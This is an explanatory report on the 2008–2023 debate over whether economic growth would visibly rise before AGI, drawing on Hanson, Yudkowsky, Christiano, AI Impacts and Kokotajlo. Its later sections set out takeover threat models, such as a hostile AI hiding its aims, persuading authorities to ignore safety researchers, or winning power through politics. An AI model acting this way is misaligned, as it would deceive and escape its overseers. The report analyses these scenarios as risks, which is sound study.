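# Would the economy visibly change before artificial general intelligence arrives?

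## The claim and the debate it came from, 2008 to 2017

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people do. Some people claim that it cannot arrive unnoticed, because weaker AI systems would first transform output, jobs and investment. This report calls that claim the economic warning argument. If it is right, society will get a warning it cannot miss from ordinary economic statistics.

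The claim matters because it affects what people should do now. The dispute is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of a later round of the debate, a gradual takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board. In a sudden one, the conventional view will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and researchers will need their safety methods ready beforehand, with no chance of trial and error.

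### Four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI capability rises without a jump. Each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so for a while the best systems are close to AGI but short of it.
2. Systems short of AGI are already very valuable. Firms would pay a great deal for a machine that does half of what an office worker does.
3. These systems spread through the economy faster than developers cover the remaining distance to AGI. Firms have to buy them, reorganise around them and get permission to use them while the developers are still working.
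4. The effect is large enough for people to see it in time, that is, while they can still do something about it.

One can accept some of these premises and reject others. Capability could climb smoothly for years while law or habit keeps the products out of most workplaces, and the statistics would show little until late. The no-jump premise is also stronger than the conclusion requires. If a jump came only after weaker systems had remade much of the economy, people would still have had warning. A jump would undermine the conclusion if it started from systems that hardly matter economically.

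### Growth rates and doubling times

Much of the dispute concerns world output, or gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Participants usually describe its growth by its doubling time, which is how long output would take to double at its current growth rate. If output doubles every T years, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
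|---|---|
| 23 years | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is close to the present pace of growth. Astral Codex Ten gives a doubling time of about 25 years, or about 2.8% a year. Over 24 years, an economy growing at 3% a year roughly doubles, one that doubles every eight years grows eightfold, and one that doubles every four years grows 64-fold. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used two of these rows to define a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

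### Hanson's economy-wide acceleration

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote about growth of this kind long before anyone used it as a warning sign. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described a world economy with a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth does. Historical trends suggested to him that the economy would switch to the fast mode in roughly 150 years.

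Ten years later he made a case from the deep past, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (June 2008). Over some two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years, another sixtyfold speedup. Each switch took much less time than a single doubling had taken under the old regime. If another switch followed the pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. (His own multiples give something slower: 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks.)

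He argued that only a change in human labour could do this. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small share of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would not change the whole economy much. Wages, however, account for about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace workers in general could have a much larger effect. Hanson thought the most likely route to such a machine within a century was whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's scanned brain.

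The magazine alone leaves it a little unclear how firmly he held the forecast. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the published opening was too bold and that his last draft had only suggested such a discontinuity might come.

Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, but his article contains at least three reasons to doubt that this would serve as a warning. He described the earlier transitions as seemingly unheralded. If the next one were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and two years after that it might have grown a million-fold. If it were more like the switch to farming, people would have even less time.

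He also observed that from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change, no particular technology had much visible effect on the figures for world output. Those years included the computer, the jet airliner and the early internet. A technology can evidently be valuable and widespread without its effect being identifiable in total output, which is a problem for the idea that people would see the effect of AI in time.

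Hanson's remaining reason comes from his picture of automation. He asked readers to imagine tasks as a landscape, with those where humans have the greatest advantage on the high ground, and machines as a rising sea. Machines take over the flooded tasks, and by doing them well they raise the value of the human work still above the water. So far the second effect had mostly outweighed the first, and workers' incomes had risen. But if the sea reached a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, because their abilities would be near the human level on most tasks. On that account, fast growth would begin when machines reached human level, so AGI and the boom would arrive more or less together, with no visible change in output beforehand.

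### Yudkowsky's single project

Hanson shared the blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and in late 2008 the two argued there for weeks over whether an AI might very quickly improve itself from weakness to dominance, an event they called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought they disagreed most about the odds that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the odds below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put them above 10%.

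Yudkowsky started from what he called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a huge space of possible designs. He saw that the thing doing the optimizing usually stays nearly fixed. Natural selection optimizes animals, but animals rarely change how natural selection works, and human brains produce science and tools, but nobody has redesigned the brain. An AI that understood its own design would be an exception, since every improvement could make it better at finding the next. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where the physics is the same at any size, but past a certain size each splitting atom sets off more than one other and the reaction runs away. Similarly, he thought an AI below some threshold would improve little, while one above it would improve very quickly, especially if it could also get far more computing power. He expected the fastest improvement once the AI could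 do AI theory as well as human researchers.

This led him to distrust growth curves. Every point on Hanson's graph came from people whose brains ran at the same speed, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for the pattern to hold once something else did the thinking. Another of his objections bears more directly on whether there would be an economic warning. He wrote that knowledge turns into material power only at the end of a long causal chain, so counting people or grain reveals little about how fast the underlying search is going. For AI, this means economic output could lag far behind capability.

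Hanson's main reply concerned locality, or whether one project could pull away from everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Although Engelbart had foreseen a great deal and had a skilled team working on this kind of self-improvement, the team never became radically productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. One AI project could leap ahead only if there were many powerful insights about the architecture of minds to be found close together. Even twenty of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it only about a million-fold, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the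 world. If AI improved mainly by accumulating content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly with no single project far ahead.

Yudkowsky tried to describe the future he thought Hanson had in mind for AI, warning that he might have it wrong. In it, many specialised systems each match or exceed human ability in their own field, but none is more capable overall than a person. They trade knowledge and skills, and the economy as a whole accelerates, like compound interest with a shorter doubling time. This is much closer to the later warning argument than the brain-emulation story is, because output changes while no single machine can do everything a person can. Yudkowsky did not think this would happen, but he allowed for a different gradual path, in which researchers push a system smoothly up to average human ability because it cannot yet improve itself. He conceded that this outcome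 would count against him to some degree.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether anyone would see a takeoff coming. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect an AI to grow from unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, without ever being both weak and visible. Yudkowsky answered that it might take some years to push an AI up to the critical point, and that his argument would hold even if the runaway phase lasted two years. Hanson replied that the AI might then be visible after one year, leaving the world another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky responded that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". The speed of a takeoff and its visibility are therefore separate questions, though people often conflate them. A takeoff inside one organisation could last long enough to matter without affecting the economic figures.

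Neither man had evidence that settled the matter. Hanson's pattern rests on two well-documented switches and some speculative earlier ones, and he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at a quarter to a half. Yudkowsky offered only qualitative predictions because, he said, his theory could support nothing finer. Hanson complained, with some justice, that nobody had tested the theory's concepts on familiar cases. They said surprisingly little about what is now the central issue, how much AI systems short of AGI would be worth. According to LessWrong's reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they returned to the wider dispute in a live debate in 2011, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and in 2017 over the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

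### 2017: no agreed signal

In 2017 Yudkowsky also published an essay against waiting to work on AI safety. People often told him that AGI was too far off for useful safety work and that they would begin when it came near. He argued that, short of a running AGI, there would be no sign that everyone recognised and that made it socially acceptable to act as though AGI were close. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm, and thought AI would only ever produce evidence like smoke coming from under a door. Smoke is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, but everybody hears an alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving the building.

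Yudkowsky based part of his case on history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi, by Yudkowsky's account, was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people doing the work could not predict a breakthrough, outsiders had little chance, because the date depends on what the leading project knows and everyone else judges by what they know themselves. He gave substantial probability to a world in which some equivalent of the Manhattan Project developed AGI with few signs visible outside it until an event equivalent to Hiroshima.

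He picked these two cases because they are striking. An aeroplane that almost flies can't carry passengers, and a reactor that almost sustains a reaction can't supply power, so economists had nothing to measure just before either succeeded. AI just short of general ability may be different, since it could already be worth buying, but the analogy can't settle whether it is.

Yudkowsky's other reasons concerned the signs people might use to judge how near AGI was. When a machine does something impressive, observers can always decide that the task was easier than they had thought. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the main lesson was that a program can play superb chess without general methods. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously because its techniques were more general, but he expected people to explain it away too. He thought expert forecasts were no better. In one survey,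 352 machine-learning researchers gave even odds of full automation within 121 years when asked about occupations, but within 44 years when asked about tasks. Rising enthusiasm and funding, he thought, might show that AGI was getting nearer, but not how near it was.

Economic change looks like a natural solution to this problem. Almost all the signs Yudkowsky considered require judging how far some technical feat is from AGI, which nobody knows. Statisticians can measure output without a view about AI. A program may win at Go by methods that work for little else, but no method that narrow will make the world economy grow at 19% a year. Governments, firms and voters already follow growth and employment, and nobody risks looking foolish by reacting to them. If weaker AI transformed the economy first, the figures might come close to creating the common knowledge that Yudkowsky said would never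 exist.

People could accept that growth had taken off and still argue about the cause, at least while the rise was modest. Yudkowsky also wanted more than a visible change. He asked for a sign that people would agree meant AGI was ten, five or two years away. A growth rate can serve as that sign only if somebody can say how much of the economy weaker systems would transform, and how long before AGI they would do it.

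## 2018: Christiano's argument that weaker systems transform the economy first

In February 2018 Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog, The Sideways View. He argued that weaker AI would radically transform the world years before the most powerful systems arrived. He also posted a short summary for others in AI safety, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, in which he said he did not really understand the opposing view and asked where its intuitions came from. Yudkowsky replied impatiently, passage by passage, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

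### Almost as good, almost as important

Christiano's summary has two premises, that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact".

Christiano's argument depends almost entirely on his claim about the impact of weaker AI, since it is hard to deny that weaker AI comes first. In the essay, he wrote that an AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would already bring growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the better system. If so, people will build the better system in a world that AI is already upending and where, he thought, everyone is probably alarmed.

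Christiano expected AI that could support, say, 50% growth a year to arrive before AI that could support 100%. He thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, because the uranium piles that fell just short of a chain reaction had no economic use. Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to a rule with a great historical track record. He did not expect AI to be another exception, because he thought the case for a jump in AI was nowhere near as strong as the case for a jump in explosives. This puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump. Whether that is fair depends on how good the track record is, and Christiano did not go through the historical cases in the summary.

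### Why "slow" means sooner

The word "slow" is misleading here. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and "moderate" for one lasting months or years. Most of what Christiano had in mind would be moderate on that scale.

Christiano thought the real disagreement was about what happens before superintelligent AI. It could arrive in the same year in a fast or a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, weaker systems matter little by comparison, and economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. In a slow takeoff, growth passes through 10%, 30% and 50% over the preceding years. At any point before superintelligent AI arrives, AI has changed the world more in the slow takeoff, which is why Christiano remarked that a slow takeoff seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner".

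This holds only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both histories. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later too, so the big changes they predict may also come later. Still, the point makes Christiano's view testable, because anyone who believes in a slow takeoff and thinks superintelligence is only a few years off should expect growth to be rising already.

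Later writers often prefer the term "continuous takeoff," which means only that capability rises without a jump. Christiano's "slow takeoff" also means that the economic effects build up before artificial general intelligence arrives.

### The four-year test

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

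The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, every steadily growing economy would pass the test. For example, if output doubled during 2040, it would also have doubled over the four years from 2037 to 2040, unless it had shrunk in the three years before.

Two invented growth paths show how this works. In both, output grew 3% a year until the first year in the table.

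| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 3% |
| Year 2 | 18% | 5% |
| Year 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Year 4 | 50% | 30% |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Output at the end of year 4, relative to the start | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Takeoff | slow | fast |

Path B counts as fast even though growth of 30% in a single year would astonish everybody, so people could still notice a takeoff that is fast by this definition. Path A counts as slow, but its four-year doubling ends just as the one-year doubling starts. People living through it would get their warning from the rising growth rate in years 1 to 3. If they waited for the four-year doubling to finish, they would have no time left before the one-year doubling began.

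Christiano's guess about 50% growth fits the definition of a slow takeoff. Output growing 50% a year multiplies by 2.25 in two years, so a two-year gap between 50% and 100% growth is enough to meet it.

The test compares one rate of growth with another and does not refer to AGI. Christiano believed that weaker systems would cause the four-year doubling, but the definition does not require this. A system able to double world output in four years might already do nearly all cognitive work as well as people do. The takeoff would then count as slow even though AGI had arrived before the boom.

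### Why anyone would build the weaker system

Christiano expected an almost-AGI to be valuable because people would be trying to make it valuable. Developers always face trade-offs, for instance between how general a system is and how fast or cheap it is to run. They pick the most useful combination they know of, and as they learn more, the best available combination improves a little at a time. (This roughly follows a reader's restatement of the argument, which Christiano accepted.) Investors would keep pushing each version towards whatever people will pay for, so he expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

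Christiano also argued that if a project can raise $X for an AGI capable of taking over the world, a weaker system at half the price would almost certainly have been a good investment six months earlier. That system could radically transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He reasoned similarly that if an AGI would give its owner overwhelming power, a rival could have spent less earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the leader's assets.

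This is a good argument against the idea that investors would ignore an enormous opportunity. It assumes that half the money buys a good part of the value, and that buyers are allowed to use the product. But six months is much shorter than the years that Christiano expected. Extending the argument that far means repeating it, with a quarter of the money a year earlier, an eighth a year and a half earlier, and so on. Going back four years takes eight halvings, which divides the budget by 256. A $10 billion project would then be preceded, four years earlier, by one with about $40 million, and it is far from obvious that a system built on that budget could begin a doubling of the world economy. Budgets need not shrink so quickly. If firms had been spending heavily for years, as Christiano expected, the earlier systems would be closer to the final one. But then the gap of years depends on that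 expectation, and the argument about profits supports only the last part of the gap.

### The objections he rejected

Christiano considered other people's reasons for thinking that an almost-AGI would be nearly worthless, or that nobody would have time to use it, and found none convincing.

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two have similar brains, but humans build power stations and chimpanzees do nothing comparable. He agreed that if an almost-AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would not be much use, and a fast takeoff would be likely.

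His answer was that evolution never optimized chimpanzees for usefulness. Natural selection favours individuals who survive and reproduce, and a group's ability to outcompete others through science is almost an accidental by-product. Selection also acts on immediate benefits, so it would not have moved chimpanzees towards science even if science would eventually have benefited them. In both technology and biology, traits that nobody is optimizing often change abruptly, while the trait being optimized changes smoothly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness directly. Christiano expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be so unlike the animal that anyone who introduced it in 2018 would almost certainly have gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

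He did not claim to know that this explanation was right, but argued that its prior probability limits how much anyone can learn from chimpanzees. Suppose that, before looking at any apes, someone gave a one-in-three chance to the explanation that evolution was aiming at something else, and that this explanation makes a human-style leap close to certain. Then even if intelligence improves smoothly like an ordinary technology, the leap had at least about a one-in-three chance of happening. Seeing it can therefore at most triple the odds that intelligence inherently improves in jumps, so a person who started at 20% would end no higher than about 43%.

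A reader raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was of roughly ordinary size but who was far better at technology than the average person. Christiano thought his answer still applied, but a bit less well, because evolution came closer to optimizing humans for technical aptitude than it did chimpanzees. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique of his whole reply, moved its writer only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. One commenter on it argued that if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, there may be simple changes to neural networks that would help as dramatically. If only complicated changes would have done so, the commenter saw less reason to think researchers will find them suddenly. Christiano's answer explains why evolution might have left a simple change unused for millions of years,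 but it gives less assurance that AI developers will already have found every such change by the time it matters.

One objection is that AGI may depend on a missing insight, or "secret sauce", without which systems stay weak. Christiano replied that technology has seldom worked this way and that he saw no reason for AGI to be more prone to it than other technologies. He thought past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked his opponents for standard examples that everyone could debate. One commenter suggested algorithms, where a new method can suddenly cut the work on typical problems a hundredfold. Christiano knew of no such case with significant economic impact. He said that even one would make him more sympathetic to the objection, and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common.

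Some people expect a threshold of generality, which Christiano called universality, beyond which a system can keep learning on its own until it reaches arbitrarily high ability. Christiano argued that if generality is so helpful, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, and systems will cross the threshold while they are still too weak to transform anything. He rejected the picture of early AI as an impaired human whose impairment shrinks each year until, quite late, the system crosses the threshold. He also thought that researchers could already have built systems past the threshold in 2018, and had not because the results would have been really slow and generality was not yet important to performance, but his case did not rest on this.

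Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand the argument that understanding "clicks", so that a system goes from grasping little to grasping nearly everything because all facts are connected. He was unsure whether there was anything in it. He did not believe that AGI would emerge as a by-product of other work, with nobody investing in the steps towards it. He expected people to see AGI coming and to spend heavily.

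The objection about deployment lag matters most to whether the economy would give warning of AGI. Firms take years to adopt today's AI, whereas a very capable system might spread almost at once, so AGI could overtake weaker systems that firms were still installing. Christiano replied that there will be systems in between, which take an intermediate time to deploy. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that weaker systems will affect the economy first. Suppose a system finished today needs ten years to spread, and the lag shrinks steadily until a system finished five years from now needs no time at all. Every system in between has an intermediate lag, yet today's system has its full effect in year ten and the last one has its effect in year five, so the effects arrive in reverse order. Weaker systems show up first in the statistics only while the lag shrinks by less than one year per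 year, and Christiano's reply doesn't show that it will shrink that slowly.

Yudkowsky's 2008 case centred on AI improving itself. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it, and will improve more slowly at that stage. He is right about the order, but his argument doesn't establish how long the mediocre stage will last. It could last five years or five weeks, and it could happen largely inside laboratories, where economic statistics wouldn't capture it.

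The last objection is that growth could jump when automation becomes complete. As long as people do any part of a job, they may be a bottleneck that limits total output, however fast the other tasks become. If machines did 99 of every 100 hours of work instantly, the remaining hour of human labour would cap the speed-up at a hundredfold, and removing the person would lift the cap. Christiano replied that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so a firm in a hurry could already let the machine work alone with nearly the same results. This reply assumes that firms are free to choose. If the law required a human to approve each decision, people would remain a bottleneck until the rule changed.

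Christiano accepted that several weak arguments might add up to a strong one. He did not think these did, because each was compatible with continuous change and with hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. This is a fair reply to the objections, but it does not show that progress will be smooth. For that, he relied on the general record of technology.

### Whether past doublings pass the test

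His definition at least lets people check one part of that record. The research group AI Impacts did this in a short study, *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The researchers asked whether, each time the economy doubled, it had already completed a doubling that took at most four times as long. They checked each date in a Wikipedia table of world output estimates, most of which came from a dataset that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998 and that reaches back to one million BC.

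AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions, both ancient. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. It also doubled in the six thousand years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, which include the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. AI Impacts was less sure about the second exception because the records are sparse. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in the previous 15,000 years, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. At that pace, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been speeding up.

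Growth after 1300 also came close to counting. Output doubled in the next 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but this didn't count because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts thought this was perhaps a different kind of event anyway, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

There are no modern exceptions. The Industrial Revolution, which Hanson described as a sixtyfold speedup, was a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition, because output went through doublings of intermediate length on the way. The transition to farming apparently was not. Fast takeoffs look very rare if we count individual doublings, but if we count only the big changes in the pace of growth, there are just two cases, one slow and one apparently fast.

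Neither count is strong evidence. The early figures seem to be mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person barely changed, so an ancient "doubling of output" is roughly a guess that the number of people doubled. The dates are also thousands of years apart, and modest errors would matter. If the doubling after 4000 BC had taken 1,500 years instead of 1,000, the six-thousand-year doubling before it would have been quick enough, and that exception would disappear. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 warning that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

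Christiano at first said his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent, but conceded he was wrong when a reader pointed him to these findings. He was sceptical of the ancient numbers and suspected that later revisions would reduce the accelerations, but he agreed that a fourfold speedup would still not look that crazy. He then compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

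### What followed for strategy

Christiano thought this mattered because it changes the situation people should plan for. He imagined AGI strategies playing out in a world where everything was already going crazy, while others imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Christiano wrote that in the slow case, it will become quite obvious that AI is going to transform the world well before it can kill everyone. Researchers will have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policy-makers will have time to understand what is happening and respond. But he expected the whole process to take only a few years, in a world that was changing very fast, so the economic warning would be short and people could easily fail unless they had already planned how to respond.

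Astral Codex Ten points out that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies. In a fast takeoff, the team that gets there first has complete control and, if it is smart, can do everything right without lobbying anyone.

A slow takeoff is not necessarily safer. One reader argued that it could leave several superintelligent systems competing, some of them hostile to human interests, so the safe ones would have to be strong enough to compete. Christiano agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and he thought a plan that worked in just one tidy scenario would probably fail in the messier real world. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that settling the question completely would probably have relatively few implications for AI safety work,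 since even Christiano's takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

Christiano was not certain of his view. In a later discussion he put the chance of a fast takeoff, with world output doubling in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, at about 30%. He gave perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expected, about as much as he gave to some other strange possibilities. These included no great acceleration at all, a single power that halts growth before output ever doubles in four years, and a rapid acceleration with only moderate automation of cognitive work. In that last case, output could take off while AGI was still some way away, which could mislead anyone using growth figures to judge how close AGI is.

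## 2020 to 2023: why growth in output may come too late to warn

Christiano expected growth to rise years before the most powerful systems arrived, while people still had time to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought nobody should count on that order. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he called economic growth an overrated guide to when powerful AI would arrive and how fast the takeoff would be.

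People had told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to world output growing 8% a year by 2025. Others had said that such AI must be at least five years away, because AI had no massive economic applications yet. Both arguments assume that growth speeds up before transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo thought it might, but that it might also speed up years too late to give warning.

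### Two effects of one cause

For Kokotajlo, a warning was useful only if it came before the point of no return, when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come when somebody deploys a hostile system, or when the system finishes training. It could also come years earlier, if weaker AI had already made things go badly wrong. He thought people would probably lose influence gradually over a long period. An economic boom that begins after that is too late to serve as a warning, even if AGI has not yet arrived.

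He saw both growth and the point of no return as effects of what AI can do. He thought space mining, fusion power and 3D printing were each unlikely to speed up the world economy within about twenty years. He therefore thought that predicting when powerful AI will arrive by extrapolating output was like predicting how much fossil fuel people will burn by extrapolating global temperature.

The date of each effect depends on when AI gains the necessary abilities and how long the effect takes to follow. Suppose systems able to speed up the economy arrive in 2030 and take six years to spread widely enough to show up in the economic figures. Systems able to cause a point of no return arrive in 2033 and take one year. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and the boom in 2036. In this example, Christiano is right that the weaker, useful system comes first, but the boom still comes too late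 to be a warning.

Kokotajlo argued that anyone who expects economic growth and the point of no return to come together has to show that both need closely related abilities and would follow those abilities after similar delays. This is a good argument for his modest conclusion that output is a noisy guide. He also believed that the point of no return would probably come first, but uncertainty alone gives no reason to favour either order. To support that belief, he needed reasons to think that growth requires harder abilities or follows more slowly.

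There is better evidence that new technologies can be slow to raise output. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, cited economists' work on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Firms had to restructure at great cost to use them, so such a technology may at first even reduce output, productivity and employment. If AI follows this pattern, these figures could be worse than usual just as its abilities were rising fast.

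### Losing control in an ordinary economy

Kokotajlo listed nine scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth in output speeds up. One is the classic fast takeoff, where all the important skills arrive together, and another is a catch-all for scenarios he had not thought of. Most of the other seven do not require a jump in capability.

An AI might take power through politics or war, and the skills for that could be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. Researchers have often been wrong about which abilities machines would gain first. Cost may matter even more, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI has to be cheaper than office workers to replace them, but a political faction needs only one very clever adviser, which could cost a million dollars a day to run. If the price fell tenfold every year, that system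 would take four years to reach $100 a day, and for much of that time it would have little effect on output.

Takeover might also be quicker. To transform an economy, firms have to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, though Kokotajlo admitted that wars often take longer. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything. Its opponents in 2020 were a small group of researchers and bloggers, and it could win by persuading the authorities to go on ignoring them, as plenty of respected people would already be doing. This scenario assumes a great deal, namely that an AI has hostile aims and can hide them, and that its developers' safety methods have failed without their noticing. In another version the AI has no aims of its own, and a company or government that dismisses the risk uses its latest AI tools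 to win the argument.

Governments might also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the world's best AI research might not be for sale, so AI could speed up growth but wouldn't. Christiano's argument that investors would fund profitable weaker systems does not help much here, because a state that wants a military lead is not looking for customers. Other countries might still notice the chips, electricity and engineers that such a programme would need, but they would not find them by watching total output. (A developer that keeps its best systems for its own work, a live issue from 2025, is a milder case.)

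AI persuasion tools might also damage people's ability to reason together so badly that AI safety problems become vastly harder to solve. Producing persuasive text doesn't require new factories, so economic output could stay on trend while this happened. Other warnings would become less useful too, because people have to agree on what they are seeing before they can act on it.

Kokotajlo also imagined AI research tools improving faster than products spread. Before a product that could push growth above 3% a year had spread enough to do so, developers would have built a series of better systems, at least one of which could bring about a point of no return very quickly. Christiano considered a similar objection about deployment lag in 2018. Kokotajlo's scenario requires these delays to shrink fast, and he did not estimate how fast they would.

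Destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo claimed that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate the growth of world output. A reader pointed out that countries with nuclear weapons are also trying to get richer, and Kokotajlo explained that by acceleration he meant growth of something like 9% a year or more.

Kokotajlo argued that having several scenarios for losing control makes it more likely that at least one happens before growth accelerates. But there are also many ways for AI to be useful, probably far more than there are ways to lose control. He answered this objection in another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He supposed that AI must automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, to accelerate growth, and it didn't seem crazy to him that by then AI could also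 cause at least one point of no return.

The 30% is a reasonable guess. If the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, and the people whose tasks AI took over moved to the remaining 70%, output would rise by about 43%. Over four years, that is about 9% a year, which is his own threshold. His reply leaves open whether the automated tasks would include those that a takeover requires.

### Europe before 1700

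Kokotajlo offered the European conquests as a precedent. On the estimates he used, world output in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. But by 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and pushed around many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. It was also pretty clear by then, as it had not been in 1000, that European culture would come to dominate the world, and people elsewhere could do little to change that. Christiano had described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo inferred that in such a takeoff, events comparable to the conquests would happen before growth noticeably accelerated.

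One reader objected that world output is the wrong measure, because growth was already unusual in the leading countries. He used population figures as a stand-in for output:

| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

On these figures, British growth had almost tripled before 1700, and world growth had doubled. Economists who have reconstructed British and Dutch output also believe that Europe began to pull ahead of Asia in the late Middle Ages. But the figures for Spain support Kokotajlo. Its population growth hardly changed between the first two periods, even though it conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century.

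Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is the better measure, since AI would presumably speed up growth in a few countries before the rest. But he still thought that an observer would not have had good reason to suspect a new, faster mode of growth until about 1700, when it was already too late. In the reader's modern equivalent, US output would double in 15 years and then again in 7, and people would conclude that something fundamental had changed only at the end of the second doubling. The reader would not have found that surprising, so by then the two mostly agreed. Kokotajlo ended up thinking that the history gave less support than he had supposed for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

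As in the AI Impacts study, the early figures are weak evidence. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, the Maddison Project, a widely used collection, takes all its estimates for the year 1 from a single 2009 paper on the Roman economy. That paper had only one price of wheat for a century of Roman Egypt.

The analogy is also flawed, because most of the conquered peoples could not have known about growth in England, whereas anyone can look up American output today. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the comparison, and he was unsure what in this history would correspond to an AI that escapes its developers' control. Still, the conquests show that people can lose control of their future to conquerors whose economy is growing at a rate that now looks negligible.

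### Gradual takeoff with sudden growth, and the reverse

Kokotajlo also thought growth was a poor measure of takeoff speed. He proposed judging the period before the point of no return by five conditions: there are smaller failures that people can learn from, the important AI systems differ from one another, many more people are worried, many projects rather than a few are making the progress, and the world is already strange and changing fast. The more of these hold, the slower the takeoff.

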